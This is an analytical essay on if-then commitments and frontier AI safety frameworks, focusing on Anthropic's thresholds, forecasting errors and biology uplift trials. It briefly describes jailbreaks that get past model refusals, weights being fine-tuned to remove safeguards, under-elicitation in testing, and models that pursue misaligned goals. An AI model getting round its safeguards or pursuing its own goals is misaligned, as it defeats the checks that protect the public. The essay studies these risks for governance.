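# The limits of if-then commitments as a way to keep advanced AI safe

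## What an if-then commitment is and what must go right for it to work

An if-then commitment is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) that if one of its models reaches a stated dangerous capability, stated safeguards will be in place, and that the developer will hold back release or further training until they are. The promise covers the most capable current models, called frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the approach in 2023. Over the next two years, most of the leading AI companies adopted some version of it in documents generally called frontier safety frameworks. California then wrote a law based on those documents, and New York and Illinois followed, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

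Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea and later gave the fullest account of it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He builds his explanation around a single example.

### A model that can coach a weapon-maker

Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of them want to. An expert who did want to make one could probably coach a novice remotely, using pictures and video. Karnofsky worries that a future model could do this coaching, which would give anyone with access to the model an expert adviser.

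The trigger in the example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He says a substantial chance might mean anything above 10%.

If a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model until it can. Karnofsky expects this to mean pausing further development once warning signs appear, since a company can hardly wait until it already has a model it is not allowed to store.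 These restrictions do not apply to models without the ability.

The two safeguards address the two ways around a model's training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. A jailbreak that works across many requests is a universal jailbreak. In 2024, Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any given date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rate of jailbreaks had been falling but was still relatively high.

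A company could stop every jailbreak and still not prevent misuse, because whoever holds the model's weights can run it on their own machines and train the refusals away. A thief can do this, and so can any member of the public if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer lets anyone download the weights. It is also hard to specify how to protect weights, because one weak practice can undo many strong ones. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both relied on guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, that match levels of security to the kinds of attacker each should stop.

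### Telling whether a model has crossed the line

The "if" half needs a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. This is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the safeguards. Most companies define theirs by uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from Amazon, whose threshold is met when a model gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", enough to reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

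Companies measure uplift against different baselines. Amazon compares a model with "publicly available tools", while OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's threshold therefore stays fixed, but if Amazon's baseline includes rival AI models, its threshold rises as they improve, and a model that would have crossed it one year may not cross it the next.

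Nobody can test for the dangerous ability directly. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give talented people without expertise basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Researchers can approximate parts of this by setting laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. They can also have a human expert act as the model over a chat channel, to learn at which steps advice helps most, and then turn the transcripts into automated tests. Both methods are slow or expensive, and most testing in 2024 used much simpler methods, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry.

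These simpler tests are rule-out tests. A model that does badly on them is very unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, because they are easier than the dangerous task, but a model that does well may or may not be one. The reassurance therefore lasts only as long as models keep failing. To address this, Karnofsky (2024) proposed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that developers prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, the model would guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show it, and Karnofsky thought the developer should then act as though the danger were present.

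A model may fail a test and still have the ability being tested, because the result shows only what the testers managed to get out of it. The same model might do better with a different prompt, extra tools, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, with no safeguards attached. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, did worse than its predecessor on some tests of biological design, and Anthropic took this as a sign that its testers might have under-elicited the model. Tests can also overstate a model's ability when it has memorised answers to similar questions.

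A developer can allow for some of this error with a safety buffer, a margin that triggers the safeguards shortly before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy based its buffer on effective compute, roughly the computing power that went into a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to have its tests give warning when a model was still about a sixfold increase away from the threshold. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the safeguards at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the threshold. The buffer works if the testers know how much effective compute would bring a model to the threshold and if ability rises fairly steadily with compute. Neither is certain, and techniques that improve a model after training can use up part of the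 margin.

### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. METR wanted each developer to name the observations that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections its current models relied on, and the tests that would give early warning. It also wanted developers to state whether they would pause if their protections fell behind, and to let outsiders check that they kept their commitments.

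Anthropic had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described its promise to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. (It withdrew that promise in version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* lists under February 2026.) OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came next, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts these three as the only detailed policies that preceded the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The three were not equally firm. Google DeepMind had not yet settled which safeguards went with which threshold, so the "then" in its commitment was largely open.

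Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay under them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu (2026) still found twelve when collecting every public version of these documents for *Silent Revision*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight signatories as having no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

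Some published frameworks are not full if-then commitments. METR's 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting release in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities in seven. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all four, and Anthropic has since changed its policy.

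### The case for it, and Karnofsky's own list of limits

Advocates start from an unresolved disagreement about how soon AI could become dangerous. Some people think it could happen very soon and would like a moratorium, while others think the worry is premature. METR argues that both groups can accept the same conditional promise, because the first expects it to require strict safeguards before long and the second expects it to require little more than routine testing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that tripwires partly avoid the need for a forecast, because they fix who must act and how without anyone having to know when.

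Advocates also value thresholds because they give a company's safety and security teams a deadline. Karnofsky imagines a company that expects models with the dangerous ability in a certain number of years, and so must hire now to have jailbreak resistance and secure storage ready by then. Anthropic reported this effect, saying that several teams had to step up hiring to be ready for its next safety level. But how useful the deadline is depends on how accurately the company estimates when the dangerous ability will arrive.

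The third argument is that voluntary commitments let companies find out what works before governments make it compulsory. Karnofsky outlined a progression from company policies to industry standards and outside audits, and then, perhaps two years later, to regulation based on practices already in use. METR also presented its proposal as a first step and wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

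There is some evidence that the promises changed what companies did. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold or saw early warnings that they were close. It is hard to know what these companies would have done without a framework. Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders have had little information for checking compliance.

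Karnofsky acknowledged several weaknesses in if-then commitments. The science behind them was very young in 2024, and he warned against assuming that it would be ready if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, so he thought regulation would have to take over, probably with international coordination. He also doubted that any test would ever fully rule out a dangerous ability, and conceded that people who think the risks are huge and imminent would therefore find the framework too lax. On the other hand, he acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a given risk outweighs the benefits that a safeguard would delay.

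If-then commitments suit some risks poorly. Harms that build up over many small incidents may be easier to notice and correct than to foresee. The most important dangers may also be ones that nobody has thought of yet. Karnofsky replies that different threats often call for the same safeguards, so strong protection for model weights might well help against a danger that no company has listed.

He still worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. As a partial answer, he suggested an escape clause that lets a developer stop keeping its promise if a competitor that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. METR's version is more demanding because the developer must first exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe. Both versions protect the developer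 from falling behind, but they don't prevent the dangerous model from being built. If every company has such a clause, one company that breaks its promise can release all the others from theirs.

Karnofsky disclosed in the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure, through his spouse, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers might discount his optimism about company promises for that reason. These ties do less to explain his view that governments should regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves.

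### Six conditions

For an if-then commitment to prevent a catastrophe from a dangerous capability, all of the following have to be true.

1. Somebody foresaw the danger, so that a threshold for it exists. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act or do research autonomously.
2. Testers see the model cross the threshold, or come near it, early enough to act.
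3. Adequate safeguards exist by then. A company can promise to have a safeguard that nobody has yet worked out how to build.
4. The safeguards work in use, against people who are trying to get past them and have time to keep trying.
5. The developer carries out the promise, including the pause, when doing so is expensive.
6. Every other developer whose models reach the same capability does likewise.

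The fifth condition covers revisions as well as open breaches, because a company can rewrite a promise it wrote itself. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The coding rules raise that figure somewhat, because they count a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. On the sixth condition, Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Two companies could therefore both keep their commitments and still treat the same capability differently.

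A chain of six conditions is weaker than any of its links. Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that each condition has a 90% chance of holding and that the six are independent of one another. The chance that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53,

or about 53%. To bring the whole chain up to 90%, each condition would need a chance of about 98.3%.

In practice, the conditions are not independent, and the chance that all of them hold depends heavily on how often their failures coincide. That chance would be 90% if the failures always coincided, but only 40% if no two ever did. Some failures are likely to coincide because they share causes. The most obvious cause is commercial pressure, which Mengesha and colleagues say tends to override voluntary restraint where nobody verifies or enforces it. A company in a close race has reasons to cut testing short,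 accept a weaker safeguard and interpret its promise loosely, and its competitors have the same reasons at the same time.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that four years in five are calm and each condition then has a 97% chance of holding, but in the fifth year a race lowers that chance to 62%. Each condition still averages 90%, and all six conditions hold together about 68% of the time, which is better than in the previous example. But nearly all of that success falls in the calm years. During the race, all six hold together only about 6% of the time, and a race is also when a company is most likely to be building the model that the promise was meant for.

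None of these percentages is the chance of avoiding a disaster. A dangerous model may never have a user who wants a weapon, and a very wide buffer can make up for poor tests. Other protections can also stop an attack after every condition on the list has failed. Bengio and colleagues write that "defence in depth", which means layering separate protections so that one can hold where another fails, can support the management of AI risks. They include layers outside AI, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. Karnofsky makes a similar point about restrictions on DNA synthesis. If these were strict enough, a novice with an excellent AI adviser might still be unable to make the weapon, whichever company had trained the adviser.

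## Forecasts that missed: predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive

Tripwires partly avoid the need for a forecast, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, but only for the trigger. A developer still has to build safeguards before it can switch them on. If it starts building only when its tests first show danger, it must either stop until the safeguards are ready or carry on without them. To avoid both, it has to know well in advance roughly when the danger will come.

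Anthropic's record gives some idea of how far in advance work on safeguards has to begin. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it was already preparing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft of its models. The October 2024 entry in the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026) describes teams still building the filters to catch dangerous requests and answers. ASL-3 first came into force in May 2025, 20 months after the first policy. Anthropic may not have needed all of that time, since it had not judged that any earlier model required the safeguards.

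### What a sixfold buffer bought

Anthropic first addressed the timing problem with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute and a test after every fourfold increase. If a new training technique gets the same result from a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

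Sixfold sounds generous until one converts it into time. In a footnote to version 2.0 of the policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute had grown 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied three yearly rates: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal 3 for improvements made after the main training run. At that pace, sixfold growth takes

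ln 6 / ln 35 ≈ 0.50 years,

or six months. Without the informal third factor it takes nearly nine. Both figures assume that a test catches the model just as it enters the buffer. In the worst case, fourfold growth between two tests leaves a margin of 6/4 = 1.5, or about six weeks at the faster pace.

None of this comes near 20 months, but Anthropic did not design the buffer to cover the whole building time. It meant the buffer to let training continue safely while the tests ran, and it promised to pause if the safeguards were still unfinished when a test gave warning. A developer that kept the buffer but gave up the pause would have between six weeks and nine months of notice, and no fallback if the safeguards took longer to build.

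Within about a year, Anthropic could not say with confidence how large its buffer was. In an October 2024 log entry, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It said that current techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Testers had no model at the threshold to measure, so they could only guess what score one would get. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

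Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold margin, but Anthropic would still run a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully assessed. It would also run one when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. The first policy had allowed three months, which Anthropic said had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Testers then had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and to forecast informally how much its results might improve before the next round. If they could not make the argument, the company would act as though the model had reached the threshold.

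This last rule puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it concerns a model that already exists, so it doesn't help a company decide when to begin work on safeguards for a model two generations away. The fourfold and six-month triggers were still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to publish a risk report every three to six months.

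### Expert-level virology, at least five years early

Outside forecasters have had trouble too. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalist forecasters chosen for strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

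For one question, participants estimated when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models reached the virologists' level.

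The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare models with the virologists. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that models had probably also reached a second level from the survey, on long-form questions about biological threats.

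The forecast was wrong by at least five years, and it was proved wrong within months. Some of the error was about the present, because participants had to guess how well the best virologists would do and how good current models were, as well as how fast models would improve. This partly excuses them, but a company setting its own timetable would face the same unknowns. A company that trusted the median and allowed 18 months to build safeguards could have waited until about the middle of 2029 to start.

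Anthropic did much better with a vaguer prediction. In September 2023, it expected its ASL-3 requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two", and they took effect 20 months later. Developers have an advantage in making such predictions because they see their own next models before anyone else. This is only one success, though, and Anthropic helped decide when the requirements applied.

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models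 would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the group with models.

People expected models to do well on a written test later than they did, and overestimated what novices could do in the lab with a model's help. A planner cannot correct both mistakes by moving every predicted date earlier. Whether high scores on biology tests show real danger is a separate question.

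Short-term forecasts have a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for 2025 with the outcomes on five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and on FrontierMath, which tests hard mathematics, and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, which tests hacking skill, it was 20 percentage points too low, apparently in part because some respondents had not extended the existing trend. People can evidently forecast well about a year ahead when they have a trend to follow. But a year may be too short to build safeguards, and the largest error was on the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability.

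### Other evidence on the pace of progress

Subject experts and skilled forecasters also underestimated AI progress outside virology, on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Models have also moved quickly towards the AI research threshold that Anthropic added in October 2024, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. That was 16 months after the threshold was added, less time than ASL-3 had taken to come into force.

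Asking more experts does not settle the timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts of AI progress, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Even a company that knew which expert to trust would therefore face a wide range of possible outcomes. Most of the forecasts also predicted much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. Those leaders see unreleased models, but they also have a commercial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough, so a planner cannot simply adopt their dates.

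### Gains after a model has been tested

Even a correct test result can go out of date without anybody training a new model. Users learn to write better prompts. Developers give the model tools, such as a search engine or software that runs its code, so it can look up or calculate what it would otherwise get wrong. A model can also use more computation at run time, by reasoning longer before it answers or trying a problem many times.

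Repeated attempts can make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, that attempts succeed or fail independently, and that the user can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A tester who allowed one attempt would report a 5% success rate, but a user who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The gain is smaller if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason or if the user cannot tell which answer is right. A novice with 50 different suggestions for rescuing a failed culture might well have that second problem.

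In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in steps). The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model as a result.

A developer can allow for later gains in a model's abilities if it can estimate them. Anthropic's first policy treated a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its training could bring out the dangerous ability. Version 2.0 required testers to allow for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, including in the months after a theft. But Anthropic described those effects as very difficult to estimate, and it counted calendar months because it had no measure of the gains themselves. If its informal estimate of a threefold gain per year is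 right, a model that starts sixfold below a threshold will be twofold below it a year later, even if no one repeats the main training run.

### When the work has to begin

The distance at which a developer must start depends on two quantities, the time it needs to build the safeguards and the time that models take to double in ability:

starting distance = 2^(building time ÷ doubling time).

Suppose, for illustration, that ability doubles every four months and safeguards take 18 months to build. To finish in time, work on the safeguards must begin 18/4 = 4.5 doublings before models reach the danger level, when they have about 1/23 of the dangerous ability. If ability doubles every three months, work must begin six doublings before, when models have 1/64 of the dangerous ability.

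A small error in the doubling time therefore has a large effect. If a company expects a doubling time of four months and starts work on its safeguards 4.5 doublings before the danger level, it expects to have 18 months. If the true doubling time is three months, it will have only 13.5, and its safeguards will be four and a half months late. To prevent that, it would have to set its starting point almost three times lower.

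The same calculation shows that the sixfold buffer was small for a signal to start building. At Anthropic's estimated growth of 35-fold a year in effective compute, 18 months of notice requires a buffer of 35^1.5, or about 200-fold. Leaving out gains made after training reduces this to about 40-fold.

No current test can reliably measure how far a model is from a dangerous ability. A model with one twenty-third of that ability will fail a demanding weapons test in much the same way as a model with one two-hundredth. Easier tests could tell the two apart, but they would show how close each model is to danger only if we knew how the easy score relates to the dangerous skill. The arithmetic also depends on danger growing smoothly. If making a weapon requires ten steps and a model can help with nine, gaining the ability to help with the tenth may matter more than several doublings on a general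 scale.

### Whether all-purpose safeguards are enough

Karnofsky thinks a developer can manage without perfect foresight because many threats call for the same safeguards. He also gives this reason in his reply about unlisted dangers.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the same ASL-3 security standard for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons and for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Security work done for one danger would therefore count towards the other, even if the company had wrongly predicted which would come first. Some protections do not depend on any one developer's timetable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Their estimate was 0.4% if AI companies also protected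 their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Karnofsky's reply helps with the question of which danger will come first, but much less with when. An all-purpose safeguard has to be ready for the earliest danger, and the more dangers there are, the sooner the earliest is likely to come. Suppose that three dangers each have a 20% chance of arriving within 18 months, independently of one another. The chance that at least one arrives in that time is

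1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

This is a good argument for starting immediately, and a company that does so doesn't need a precise date. But it must still decide how much money and how many staff to commit before any test has shown a danger, and an uncertain forecast makes that decision easy to put off.

Safeguards are also less interchangeable than the reply implies. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing about a model that pursues goals of its own, which is why Anthropic attached a separate requirement about misaligned goals to its AI research threshold. Safeguards also differ in strength. The ASL-3 standard covers criminals and terrorists, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. The same policy called for protection against theft by states for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. A company that builds the first level of protection early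 may not have the second ready in time, so it still needs to estimate when it will need it.

A developer that has started too late can use cruder measures in the meantime. Version 2.0 of the policy allowed Anthropic to block a model's answers, switch users to a weaker model for the dangerous subject, or move the weights to an isolated network, provided that these measures gave the same assurance as the full safeguards. Some of these measures take far less time than building a precise filter. But they also affect legitimate users, such as virologists who lose a useful assistant, and the company has to accept these drawbacks when its new model is most valuable.

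## Anthropic's biology and AI research thresholds: when tests cannot say whether the line was crossed

Even a developer whose safeguards are ready in time must judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for switching them on. Anthropic has published its reasoning about two such thresholds, one on weapons and one on AI research. In both cases, its models became too capable for the tests to show they were safe, but nobody yet had good evidence that they were dangerous.

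### The decision of May 2025

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes its tests of Claude Opus 4, a model crosses the weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic measures this help against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. It ran no chemical tests of its own and left nuclear and radiological risks to a US government agency, so its published evidence is about biology.

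Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* confirms that the testers still had to show that Claude Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. Their results were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude | Uplift up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53× |
| The model works through two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% points to it | 83% and 72% |
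| Virology Capabilities Test | The average virologist's score, 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model already was |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

The planning trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans, and the internet group averaged 25% while the Opus 4 group averaged 63%. The uplift was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

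With groups this small, the figure is very rough. Anthropic gives each average a margin of 13 percentage points. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as 50/38 ≈ 1.3 or as high as 76/12 ≈ 6.3, a range from almost no help to past the danger line. The trial could have cleared the model, but it could not have shown the model to be dangerous by Anthropic's standard. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans from the other group would give a measured uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative measure, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the gap between the two scores.

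The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 passed the threshold for positive evidence of danger on one virology task, and on the other it scored in the range where Anthropic wanted further evaluation. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days seeking dangerous help from the model. They saw substantially more risk at some steps towards a weapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

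Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and called this a "precautionary, provisional action". It had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, and it reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model was below it. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, stayed under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

### What a passed test is worth

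Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A little arithmetic shows why these lose their value as models improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 98% of the time. While models are still weak, harmless ones pass only 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

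(0.2 × 0.02) ÷ (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.90) ≈ 0.6%.

That is strong reassurance. Now suppose that models in general have improved, so that harmless ones pass 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

(0.2 × 0.98) ÷ (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 20.5%.

The reviewer is back where they started. The reassurance has gone, and no evidence of danger has replaced it.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic still judged that the model did not need ASL-3. By the time Opus 4 took the test, passing it no longer gave the company much information. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, more than double the virologists' average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model leaves out several other biology tests because models had saturated them and the results could neither rule out the danger nor establish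 it.

A developer needs something closer to Karnofsky's ideal experiment to show that a model is dangerous. The planning trial was a small, paper-based version of that experiment, and a convincing version would have novices work in a laboratory.

### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, the Active Site trial whose outcome most forecasters overestimated. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI models, in 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

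The researchers set five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid precisely, keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, assembling two rings of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three are the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The models ran without safety filters.

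Four of the 77 people with models completed this core, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

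Other measures in the same trial slightly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, which was just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step. Pooling all the tasks in an analysis designed after the fact, the researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for these models and these users.

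Whether that result crosses a threshold depends on the measure used. An uplift of 2.62 is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial. But 2.62 times the control group's 6.6% success rate is about 17%, and Karnofsky suggested that anything above a 10% chance of success might be substantial. Neither comparison is quite fair, because these participants had a stocked laboratory and separate, simplified tasks, while a real attacker would have to find the materials and join the steps together.

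The models available in the trial included Claude Opus 4, so the null result is some evidence that the model behind the May 2025 activation was not yet much help to novices in the lab. It is much weaker evidence about later models, which may succeed where earlier ones failed. A large uplift would have been more informative about them, because a stronger model is unlikely to help people less than a weaker one did. Some of the failures also look fixable. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the DNA assembly task, and 40% of the participants who had models never showed them a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

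Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and in cell culture the people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. This finding may hold for longer, because if people learn to handle cells by watching and practising, better answers to written questions may not quickly make the work easier.

### Biology in 2026: the same doubt, one level higher

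When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. In the Active Site trial, for example, participants finished in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, after Anthropic had released both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

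By then, a similar difficulty had appeared at the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In one trial, experts with doctoral-level training wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 8.4 for Opus 4. These scores suggest that Opus 4.6 was less useful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.6 group had three days, the Opus 4.5 group four and the Opus 4 group two, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the models.

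After consulting experts, Anthropic also lowered the warning threshold for this trial from an average of 4.5 failures to 1.8. The change did not affect the verdict, since the average of 6.6 was above both thresholds, but a future model will have to do considerably better to fall below the new one. Opus 4.6 also became the first Claude model to pass the rule-out threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CBRN-4 but admitted that the conclusion was less clear than it would have liked.

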